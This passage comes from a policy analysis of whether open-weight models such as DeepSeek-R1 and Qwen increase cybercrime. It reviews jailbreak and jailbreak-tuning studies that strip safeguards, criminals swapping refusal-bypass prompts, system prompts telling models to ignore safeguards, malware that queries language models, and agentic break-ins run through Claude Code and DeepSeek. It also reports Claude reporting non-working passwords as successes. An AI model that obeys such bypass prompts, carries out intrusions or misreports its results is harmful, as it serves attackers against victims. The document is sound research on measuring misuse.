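DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, was an open-weight reasoning model, a newer kind of model than Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, four months earlier. DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance on par with o1 in its release notice, and VentureBeat quotes the developers comparing R1 with a version of o1 dated 17 December. By DeepSeek's account, the open-weight lag was between five weeks and four months, depending on which version of o1 is the starting point.

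Little in the release restrained misuse. R1's MIT licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the model for any purpose, whereas Meta's licence at least prohibited military use. The developers' paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), acknowledges that jailbreaks can get the model to produce dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, that its reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that further training could remove its protections. The paper rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the GPT-4o of May 2024. It rates R1's safety much higher with DeepSeek's "risk control system" added, but people who run the weights themselves can leave that system out.

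R1 is the best candidate among the language models for a before-and-after comparison because it had near-frontier ability, weak safeguards and an exact release date. The comparison is still difficult because DeepSeek released much more than weights that month.

### The app and the weights

Late in 2024, DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 on its website, free for up to 50 messages a day. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the preview as comparable to o1-preview on several tests of mathematics and problem-solving. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) reports that a free phone app followed on 10 January and that the app ran on DeepSeek-V3, an older model.

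| Date | What became available |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Free web preview of R1, with a daily limit |
| 10 January 2025 | Free phone app, running V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 on DeepSeek's website |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 through a paid programming interface, at about 1/27 of o1's price for output |
| 20 January 2025 | Weights of R1 and of six smaller models trained on its output |

A researcher who starts the "after" period on 20 January would measure the combined effect of the weights, a free chatbot, a cheap programming interface and a burst of publicity. Securelist, the security firm Kaspersky's research site, calls DeepSeek the first service to offer a reasoning model to a wide audience. Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) estimated that the app, which people could use without the weights, had more than a million downloads within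 about two weeks of its launch.

If DeepSeek had offered R1 only as a service, everything in the table except the last row could have been the same. Suppose that 30 extra incidents a month followed the release. If 27 of them came through the app and the programming interface, publishing the weights accounts for at most three. If only three came that way, the recorded total would be the same, but publishing the weights could account for up to 27.

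NIST (2025), the American standards agency that includes CAISI, reported in September that downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. But download counts don't show how much the models were used or misused, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers, and a hobbyist can download it ten times without doing any harm.

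### The warnings of early 2025

Within a month of R1's release, researchers had published two sets of results that made the model look dangerous, one on its knowledge of hacking and the other on how easily its refusals could be overcome.

*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025), a study from MITRE, tested language models for their use in offensive cyber operations. MITRE is a non-profit that does research for the American government. One of the study's three tests consists of multiple-choice questions about attackers' techniques, and R1 was the first model the team had seen answer more than 90% correctly. On the 183-question version, R1 scored 91.8% and the closed GPT-4o scored 85.2%, a difference of 12 questions, according to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*. R1 was far slower than GPT-4o.

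A lead of 12 questions over a model that anyone could already use suggests a small marginal risk, at least in terms of knowledge. De Gregorio (2025) draws a stronger conclusion in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, citing the result as evidence that open models help more people automate attacks, though he grants that multiple-choice tests have limitations. An attacker has to do more than recognise the right answer. MITRE's team also had models act as attackers in a simulated network, but the progress it highlighted there was by Llama and Mixtral models, not R1.

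OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation for software security, had less success with DeepSeek. Its team set GPT-4o and Claude five hacking tasks in a deliberately vulnerable web shop, but the DeepSeek models it ran locally failed even the preliminary tasks. These were probably smaller models, because the full R1 has 671 billion parameters and, at one byte per parameter, takes up about 671 gigabytes, slightly more than a server with eight H100 chips can hold. The result therefore reflects what a hobbyist could do in February 2025 more than what R1 could do at its best.

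*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared refusals in an open-weight model with those in three closed models that customers could fine-tune through the provider: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The open model was R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The researchers did not fine-tune the full R1.

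The researchers trained each model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, and added a jailbreak phrase to the requests in training and in the test. OpenAI and Anthropic screened training data, so for their models the researchers mixed 100 harmful examples with 4,900 harmless ones. They used a standard benchmark to score how specific and convincing the answers to forbidden requests were. Before the training, the models refused almost everything and none scored above 6%, but afterwards all four scored above 80%.

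The closed models were therefore about as easy to corrupt as the open one, as long as their providers sold fine-tuning. FAR.AI's full paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), extended the finding to newer models. The researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, among others, and found several newer models more vulnerable than older ones. Fine-tuning a closed model cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models they checked for side effects scored roughly the same as before on a test of general knowledge.

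These results suggest a lower marginal risk from R1, because in early 2025 a determined criminal could have made a compliant model out of GPT-4o instead. Some marginal risk remains because a fine-tuned GPT-4o stays on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI can filter its answers, while DeepSeek can't impose a filter on somebody else's copy of R1. Murphy and colleagues point out that a simple filter on the models' answers would have defeated their attacks on the closed models, and they were surprised at how little the providers had done.

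The scores can also overstate how useful a model would be to a criminal. One version of the distilled R1 scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the quality had dropped sharply.

The FAR.AI team tested the full R1 with jailbreak prompts alone, which require no training. R1 was somewhat easier to jailbreak than the closed models, especially for non-violent crimes such as fraud and hacking. NIST found that R1-0528, a May 2025 update, still complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

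According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights itself, so the 94% figure doesn't reflect any protection added by DeepSeek's hosted service. The American models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The poor resistance to jailbreaks was therefore a weakness of DeepSeek's models rather than an inevitable result of publishing weights, although anyone can train the refusals out of gpt-oss too.

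### Early criminal use

None of these tests involved a criminal or a victim, but evidence of real criminal use appeared about three weeks after the release. Check Point Research reported it in the week of 10 February 2025. Check Point's *CPR Finds Threat Actors Already Leveraging DeepSeek and Qwen* describes criminals using Qwen to write infostealers, swapping prompts that bypassed DeepSeek's refusals, and sharing ways to use DeepSeek against banks' fraud checks. Some were using ChatGPT, Qwen and DeepSeek together to fix and improve scripts for sending spam.

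Check Point described this as a quick shift away from ChatGPT, which overstates the evidence. The firm gave examples but no counts, and the spammers had added new models while still using ChatGPT. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025), which also discusses DeepSeek and Qwen, still names ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface as the most popular among criminals. Check Point's head of threat intelligence said that criminals seemed to be experimenting most with Qwen, which had received less press attention than R1, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Eye DeepSeek, Alibaba LLMs for Malware Development*.

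None of the February examples clearly depended on open weights. People who trade prompts for getting past refusals are using a model that still refuses some requests, such as the one on DeepSeek's free website. At that point, Check Point was still only predicting that uncensored variants of DeepSeek and Qwen would appear. In a later report, it listed free tiers among the things that attract criminals to these models, and free tiers are a feature of hosted services.

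Some criminals exploited DeepSeek's name without using the model. Securelist describes several groups of websites that imitated DeepSeek's chatbot page and gave visitors malware disguised as an app. A researcher who searched incident reports for "DeepSeek" would find a jump in early 2025 partly because of these sites.

By 2026, investigators were finding DeepSeek used in automated attacks. Black & White Path's *Hackers Pipeline FortiGate Attacks with DeepSeek and Claude*, a second-hand account, describes an exposed server from February 2026 whose operators had given DeepSeek and Claude information about FortiGate firewalls. If the account is right, the attackers also relied on Claude, a closed model, so it would be hard to say how much DeepSeek added.

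### An autonomous attacker in 2026

The most detailed case comes from Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in a report that the news site IT Brew dates to 30 July 2026. A Chinese-speaking hacker had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model run commands on a computer, and sent the agent orders through the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42 got the logs because the agent accidentally published the hacker's files, as mentioned earlier.

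In one session on 7 May 2026, after an initial instruction, the agent downloaded public attack code for a known flaw and found 84 servers running the affected product. Only one looked vulnerable, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent then compared ten product families and picked a much more common one with a different known flaw. It found about 25,000 installations in China, sampled roughly 100 and probed about 40 of those. Three were running outdated versions, but the agent couldn't get past their access controls. The log ends after it scanned more than 50 further targets without success.

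The hacker had more success with manual attacks, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets, but this figure combines the autonomous and manual attacks, and the hacker had deleted a list of further targets. The success rate of each method is therefore unknown, and the two can only be compared roughly.

Secondary accounts mixed up the manual and autonomous attacks. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* assigns all 460 targets to the manual attacks. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, attributes the data theft to the AI-driven attacks. A researcher using that database would therefore record a successful autonomous attack, although Unit 42 found only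 failed ones.

AI may still have helped the hacker decide which flaws to try in the manual attacks. The hacker also ran a service that collected announcements of new flaws from 17 sources and used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones, though Unit 42 doesn't connect this service with the successful attacks.

Unit 42 does not identify the version of DeepSeek, but R1 was more than 15 months old by the time of the session, so the model was more likely one of its successors. The configuration files show that the agent sent its requests directly to DeepSeek's own paid API, not to a copy on the hacker's hardware. The hacker could have done the same if DeepSeek had never published any weights, so this was not openness-dependent misuse.

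How much each provider tolerated seems to have mattered more. The hacker had also set up OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools through an intermediary. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed belonged to the campaign. The recovered logs show only connection tests and routine set-up with Claude. Unit 42 reports no similar action by DeepSeek and infers that the hacker settled on the most permissive model. That is plausible, although a hacker in China may also have preferred a cheap domestic service that needed no intermediary.

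This case didn't depend on open weights, but they would have mattered if DeepSeek had closed the account, because the hacker could then have switched to another company hosting the model or run a private copy. Open weights therefore limit what DeepSeek could achieve through stricter enforcement.

Unit 42 argues that the autonomous attacks nearly succeeded, since servers with weaker settings would have been susceptible. The company sells protection against such attacks, but its argument is reasonable because an attacker can easily repeat the method against thousands of machines. One recovered session is not enough to estimate how often it would work.

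### Looking for a break in the record

These cases show that criminals adopted DeepSeek, and some of them quickly. Whether crime increased is a question for data collected over time, and the series discussed so far are poorly suited to answering it:

| Series | What it covers around January 2025 | Why it can't show an effect of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AbuseIPDB and Chainabuse reports | Nothing, as the data end in October 2023 | No period after the release |
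| Machine-written spam, Columbia and Barracuda | At least 51% of the spam by April 2025 | Measures a share of text and doesn't identify the model |
| Attacks by "AI-enabled" groups, CrowdStrike | 89% more in 2025 than in 2024 | Yearly totals that combine all models |
| AI posts in Dread's money-laundering community | The first mention, around the end of February 2025 | Five mentions in eight years |
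| AI abuse videos found by the IWF | 1,286 in the first half of 2025, against two a year earlier | R1 produces only text |

An interrupted time series of the videos in the last row, with its break in January 2025, would show an enormous jump even though R1 could not have made any of them. CrowdStrike's 89% is easier to attribute to R1 because it compares the year before R1 with the year after, but new versions of ChatGPT could explain it just as well.

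No published series appears to show a break that researchers could attribute to R1, and none would reliably have shown a moderate one. Waiting for more data would not have helped much, because R1-0528 replaced the original after four months and further DeepSeek models followed, up to V4-Pro in 2026. In the earlier example of a database with 20 incidents a month and no trend, the difference between the monthly averages for the 12 months before R1 and the four months after it has a standard error of √(20/12 + 20/4), or about 2.6 incidents a month. For an 80% chance of detection, the true rise would have to be about 7.2 incidents a month, or 36%, and researchers would still not know whether the weights or the free app had caused it.

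## Qwen and other models that run on ordinary hardware

Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, has no single release date as R1 does, because Alibaba often releases new generations, in many sizes and with special versions for tasks such as programming. Many of these models run on ordinary computers. At half a byte per parameter, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card, while the full R1 would take up about 335 gigabytes. Much of the well-documented misuse of open weights involves models the size of that Qwen model or smaller, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama that CopyCop probably used.

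### Why Qwen has no treatment date

Qwen spread gradually among uncensored variants. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for such variants and copies of them. In the first quarter of 2024, 1% of new entries were based on Chinese models. That share reached 55% by the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Qwen accounts for 80% of the entries based on Chinese models. 10a Labs thinks people chose Qwen mainly because it was widely available, and no single release explains the rise.

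Suppose Alibaba makes one notable release every four months. If a researcher compares the 12 months before a release with the 12 months after it, each period contains at least two other releases. The comparison then measures only what one version added for criminals who could already use the previous ones, which may be very little.

A researcher could give up on a single date and measure exposure instead. In the equation for an interrupted time series, Xₜ, the number of Qwen copies in use in month t, would replace the terms for the release:

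Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Tₜ + β₂Xₜ + εₜ

Here β₂ is the number of extra incidents for each extra copy. Xₜ tends to grow steadily over time. If it grew by exactly the same amount every month, a researcher could not use the equation to separate the effect of Qwen from the ordinary trend, β₁. The researcher would need months in which the use of Qwen rose or fell sharply for reasons unrelated to crime.

### Malware that asked Qwen for commands

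Ukraine's national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported the clearest case of a Qwen model being used in a real attack. Its *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) describes emails that government bodies received in July 2025, apparently from a ministry official. The attachment contained a program called LAMEHUG, which sent fixed written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's API and ran the commands that came back. The commands gathered information about the computer and collected documents, which the program then sent to the attackers.

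CERT-UA linked the operation, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), an English statement from CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, repeats the attribution but does not name the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group confirmed both the attribution and the model in November 2025. It had seen APT28 use the malware, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL, in June, and said this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in live operations.

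The model was well behind the frontier. Alibaba released it in November 2024, before R1 came out, and it was small enough to run at home. But the attackers used Hugging Face's service, probably with stolen access tokens, according to Google. Hugging Face could have cut the program off from the model by cancelling those tokens.

A closed model could probably have done the same job, because LAMEHUG's requests resembled routine system administration and safeguards were unlikely to block them. Google also found an experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, that used the company's closed Gemini model to rewrite the program's own code, and disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. LAMEHUG is therefore a case of open-weight model misuse that did not depend on the model being open.

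Qwen may also have added little harm. A programmer could have written the same commands in advance, as the makers of ordinary spyware do. Generating them during the attack may mainly have made the program harder for antivirus software to recognise.

Billy Leonard of Google said in Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) that the company was concerned about hackers downloading open models and weakening their safeguards. Incident responders told Axios that most attackers still relied on common methods such as phishing and stolen passwords, and did not need AI to do damage.

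### PromptLock, a false positive

In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock. PromptLock used a private copy of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. ESET found the samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to scan. It had not seen PromptLock used in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

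PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. Its lead author, Md Raz, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that his team had uploaded the program during final testing and that ESET did not know where it came from. He said coverage spread widely because people presented the program as "in the wild", meaning used by real attackers. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms its origin.

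In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack without a human operator. They used only open models, partly because commercial providers block such requests and may suspend the account, and partly to show what an attacker could do with ordinary hardware and no outside provider. The models produced working components and completed attacks in several test environments.

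This is some evidence that open weights could help a ransomware gang. But the experiment started with the attacker already inside the victim's computer, and it did not include spreading to other machines or evading security software. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the program does not work outside the laboratory.

PromptLock, which became public within a month of gpt-oss's release, was a ransomware prototype with no criminal and no victim. To a researcher looking for misuse, it would have looked like an ideal case because it used a private copy of a named open-weight model. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) says that nobody deployed the program maliciously, but a researcher who only counted entries in the incident database could still mistake it for misuse.

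Google's November report listed five malware families with AI features. One of them merely contained text intended to mislead AI security tools. The other four used models:

| Malware | Model | How it reached the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Hugging Face's service | Real attacks |
| PROMPTLOCK | gpt-oss-20b | Private copy | University prototype |
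| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google's service | Experimental |
| QUIETVAULT | Not specified | AI tools already on the victim's computer | Real attacks |

Two of these programs used open-weight models, but one was a prototype and the other relied on a hosted service. The list therefore contains no confirmed attack that needed downloadable weights.

### Counting uncensored variants

Uncensored variants are easy to find. *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026), by the security company ThreatDown, reports 6,644 on Hugging Face. The company searched the names of all public models for five labels, such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", then merged duplicates among the 15,865 uploads it found. People and programs downloaded these models more than 22 million times in the 30 days to 4 July 2026, an average of about 3,300 times per model.

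Other researchers have reached quite different totals:

| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | To March 2025 | Uncensored models | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Same period | Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| ThreatDown | July 2026 | Distinct models with one of five labels | 6,644 |

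These figures don't form a trend, because the oldest total, from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), is also the largest. The difference probably comes from the methods. That study used machine learning to identify uncensored models among more than 700,000, while ThreatDown counted only models with an explicit label. Using a single method, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that the number of newly created uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

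The people who publish the models choose the labels, and ThreatDown did not test whether the models behaved as labeled. Sokhansanj's study of 8,608 uncensored models, as cited by 10a Labs, found that such models complied with 74% of unsafe requests, so a model labeled uncensored may still refuse. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to classify the models in its own count, without human review.

These download figures measure use no better than DeepSeek's do, and the averages don't show how widely downloads vary between models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports a mean of 15,461 downloads per model, but only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000.

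Many people also want these models for legal purposes, such as writing erotic fiction or testing their own security. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as malicious by design and the rest as ambiguous. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and all the applications together had about 11,600 stars, or roughly seven each. Publishing a malicious program doesn't show that anyone has used it against a victim.

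ThreatDown's title suggests a closer link to crime than its evidence supports. Like Google, the company found that criminal AI services, such as WormGPT, largely repackaged or resold legitimate frontier models, including those from Anthropic and xAI as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba. ThreatDown sells protection against cyberattacks, and it doesn't say in its announcement how many attacks involved the 6,644 variants.

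### Servers left open to the internet

Some people who run their own models accidentally leave them open to strangers. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published a survey of servers running Ollama, the program for local models that Dougan used. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning.

The January total is cumulative, so it greatly overstates how many servers were available at any given moment. The scans detected 36% of the servers only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, a separate investigation, found 10,600 exposed servers, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions.

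Most of the servers ran fairly small models. Llama was the most common family, followed by Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. These instructions don't change a model's weights, and the survey doesn't report what share of models had altered weights.

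The researchers could read the system prompts, or standing instructions, of about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity, according to MEXC's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story. Models with such prompts made up just under 2% of all those observed, though some of the unread prompts may have been harmful too. A harmful prompt is better evidence of intent than a download, but it doesn't show that an attack happened.

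The owners of these servers may also be victims. An outsider can use an exposed model to write spam while the owner pays for the electricity. This kind of abuse depends on open weights, since the servers exist only because people can download them. A SentinelOne researcher told Reuters that some of the activity was obviously criminal, but the survey does not measure how much.

OECD's incident record *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, whose summary is AI-generated, goes beyond the survey in saying that hackers are exploiting thousands of models for scams, disinformation and child abuse material. It classifies the survey as an incident with realised harm, but also states that the underlying article describes no single incident. A researcher using the database would therefore count the availability of servers as harm.

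### What connects a download to a crime

A downloaded model causes harm only if someone runs it, asks it for help with a crime, gets an answer that works and uses it successfully against a victim. *Dark AI*, published in June 2026 by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, covers whether the answers work. BI.ZONE's specialists tested the most popular uncensored models and found that none could produce a ready-to-use attack tool. The best scripts were well designed, but critical parts were broken or only partly worked, and the worst scripts did not run.

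BI.ZONE concluded that these models could save time for experienced attackers but could not make up for a novice's lack of skill. Its summary does not name the models or describe the tests, so nobody can check how hard the testers tried. The result fits the complaints about local models that Check Point found on criminal forums, but it applies to models available by mid-2026 and may not hold for later ones.

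The same specialists analysed more than 7,400 underground posts about AI. More than 77% were about ways around the restrictions of public models, and 22% were about uncensored ones. BI.ZONE also reports that AI-assisted targeted attacks rose by 93% in 2025 and then threefold in early 2026. In the summary, BI.ZONE doesn't explain how analysts identified these attacks or which models the attackers used.

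Another reason the number of variants is a poor measure of danger is that once one good uncensored model is available, thousands more may add little. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of uncensored versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release, but a criminal with one suitable version would have little use for the rest.

In November 2025 a new tool made it much easier to remove a model's refusals. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. This sudden, nearly fourfold increase in supply allows a rough test of whether misuse rose with it. No Qwen release provides a similar increase with a clear starting date.

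The number of new applications on GitHub had begun to accelerate months earlier, rising from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. 10a Labs connects this growth with improvements to Ollama's library, which lets a developer install a model with a single command. Developers seem to have needed a convenient model more than a wider choice of models. A researcher could use the same November date to look for a change in crime, but would face the usual difficulty that new models came out at about the same time.

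Recovered files provide a more direct connection. A strong case would show that the attacker had a particular uncensored variant, that a closed model had refused the request, and that the attacker used the variant's answer in a successful attack. The user in the Cisco Talos logs who switched to an uncensored model after a refusal meets the second condition, and that model completed the task.

Police could also record which AI models they find on every computer they seize in cybercrime cases, whether or not they suspect AI was involved. This would give researchers an adoption rate that they could compare from year to year and that wouldn't depend on how much attention AI was getting. Researchers would still need the logs to find out what the models had contributed.

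### The lag to a model that is cheap to run

Most estimates of the open-weight lag, including those in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), measure the near-frontier lag, which is the time until an open model first matches a closed one, whatever hardware the open model needs. The cheap-to-run lag is the longer wait until a model with the same ability can run on a home computer.

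Llama 3.1 8B runs on an ordinary gaming computer and outscored GPT-3.5 Turbo in Meta's tests. Meta released it in July 2024, 20 months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a GPT-3.5 model. Roughly that level of ability therefore took at most about 20 months to reach ordinary hardware. Epoch AI later estimated that frontier performance reaches a consumer graphics card in a year or less, which suggests that the delay has shortened, although the estimate concerns more capable models.

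The relevant lag depends on the attacker. A spy agency or a wealthy gang can rent servers and use a large open model as soon as it comes out. Someone who uses a hosting company can too, though the company may close their account. The lag before a comparable model runs on ordinary hardware applies to people who need a private copy but can't afford the hardware for a large model.

A single figure for the lag would hide how much time defenders have against different attackers. Suppose that defenders have two months' warning of a capability, that the near-frontier lag is six months and that the cheap-to-run lag is 12 months. A defence that takes a year to build would arrive four months too late against attackers with rented servers, but two months early against those who rely on home computers.

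For much common crime, both lags have already passed. Small open models can write a convincing scam email, rewrite a news story or generate the simple commands that LAMEHUG requested. A new near-frontier model adds little for offenders who need only this kind of help, so a flat crime rate after its release is weak evidence about whether defenders used the latest window well. The important release for these crimes was the first small model good enough for the task, which may have attracted little attention.

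## Attacks made with closed models during the lag

If attackers can already do serious damage through closed models, the open-weight lag delays harm less than the time-window argument implies. The lag may still help defenders, because the provider of a closed model can notice an attack made through its service, close the attacker's account and warn the victims. Several operations that became public between late 2025 and mid-2026 provide evidence on both points.

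### What attackers did before open models caught up

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators chose the targets and left 80–90% of the tactical work to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

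Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's disclosure because it included no technical traces of the attack.

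VoidLink, a toolkit for attacking Linux systems, is a case of malware development rather than a campaign. When Check Point Research found the first samples in December 2025, it thought several developers had written them. Plans recovered later divided the work among three teams and allowed up to 30 weeks. But Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes that one person probably built the toolkit with TRAE SOLO, the paid tier of a ByteDance coding tool. About a week after the project began, the program worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point discovered this only because the developer had left a directory open on a server. The report doesn't say which model the coding tool used, so VoidLink is clearly misuse of a commercial service, but the model may not have been closed. The report mentions no victims.

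The third case concerns a much less skilled attacker. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026) describes how he used Claude Opus 4.5 and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to breach at least 14 companies. He often gave only vague instructions, and Claude identified exposed services, wrote the attack code and collected the data. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude's safeguards flagged nine policy violations and OpenAI's flagged one. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, most of these came when he asked how to make money from data he had already stolen. The logs don't show whether he made any.

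The attacker had put his AI agents on someone else's server, and the server's owner, not either provider, brought this case to light. The owner noticed the intrusion, copied the attacker's files and passed them to the researchers. The attacker was also using a Claude installation stolen from a software developer, and had several more in storage. Banning the account would have cut off the developer too, and might have stopped the attacker only until he switched to one of the others.

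Check Point describes two more operations from the same months. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies that held tax, patient and election records. The attacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands. The operator of Bissa Scanner, a mass break-in platform with more than 900 confirmed compromises, used Claude to maintain the platform's code and pick out the most valuable access.

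| Case | Scale | Model or tool | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Claude Code | Anthropic's monitoring |
| VoidLink | Over 88,000 lines of malware, no victims reported | TRAE SOLO, model not named | Directory left open |
| OALABS case | At least 14 companies breached | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Owner of a hijacked server |
| Mexican agencies | Nine agencies breached | Claude Code and GPT-4.1 | Files on the attacker's servers |
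| Bissa Scanner | Over 900 compromises | Claude | Operator's exposed server |

The attackers in these cases did not have to wait for open-weight models. It is harder to say how much harm the closed models added. GTG-1002 relied mostly on existing open-source hacking tools, and a state could have hired more people to use them. The OALABS attacker seems to have depended on Claude for skills he lacked, so the model probably made more difference to him.

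Only one of the five cases became known through a provider. That is a poor record if closed models are meant to make misuse visible, but the list leaves out most of what providers catch. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and publishes case studies of only the most notable operations. Nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed.

### Looking for the same campaigns on open models

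If access to closed models mattered mainly because they were better, similar campaigns should appear on open models once those are as capable. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) cites an independent evaluation of the open-weight Kimi K2.5, released two months later, which found it competitive with Opus 4.5 on structured cyber tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. GLM-5.2 is a closer match. On AISI's simulated network, it equalled a closed model released almost seven months before it, at about the same time as Opus 4.5. The security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

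June 2026, when GLM-5.2 came out, is therefore a reasonable starting date. By early October, three published cases came close to a comparable campaign on an open model:

| Source | Open-weight model | Part played by other models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | DeepSeek, through its own service | OpenAI's Codex, unclear | Autonomous attacks failed, manual ones succeeded |
| Deepwatch | DeepSeek V4-Pro, access not stated | Claude Code ran commands | Attacks on targets in three countries |
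| Cisco Talos | Uncensored model, not named | A censored model refused | User data and wallet records taken |

The hacker in the Unit 42 case had the most success when he worked by hand, and a closed model may have helped him with that work. He had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the directories where he developed attack code. Unit 42 found a notable overlap between those directories and the successful campaigns, but it couldn't confirm that he had used Codex because it recovered no Codex conversations. He had also set up Qwen, GLM and Kimi models but barely used them.

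Suspected Chinese state operators attacked government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, according to a summary by the security company Deepwatch of a report by another firm, Hunt.io. The operators used DeepSeek V4-Pro to analyse targets and rewrite attack code that had failed, and Claude Code to run commands on the machines they had broken into. The campaign resembles GTG-1002 in its aims and methods, but because the operators relied on both models, it can't show that an open model would have been enough.

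The strongest evidence involving an open model is Cisco Talos's case of the user who turned to an uncensored model after a refusal. He was a Spanish-speaking attacker who wanted to steal cryptocurrency through small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. He spent a long time trying to persuade the first model to help, but the uncensored one did the work quickly. His agent then exploited flaws in real apps. It took the records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets from one app and prepared a withdrawal.

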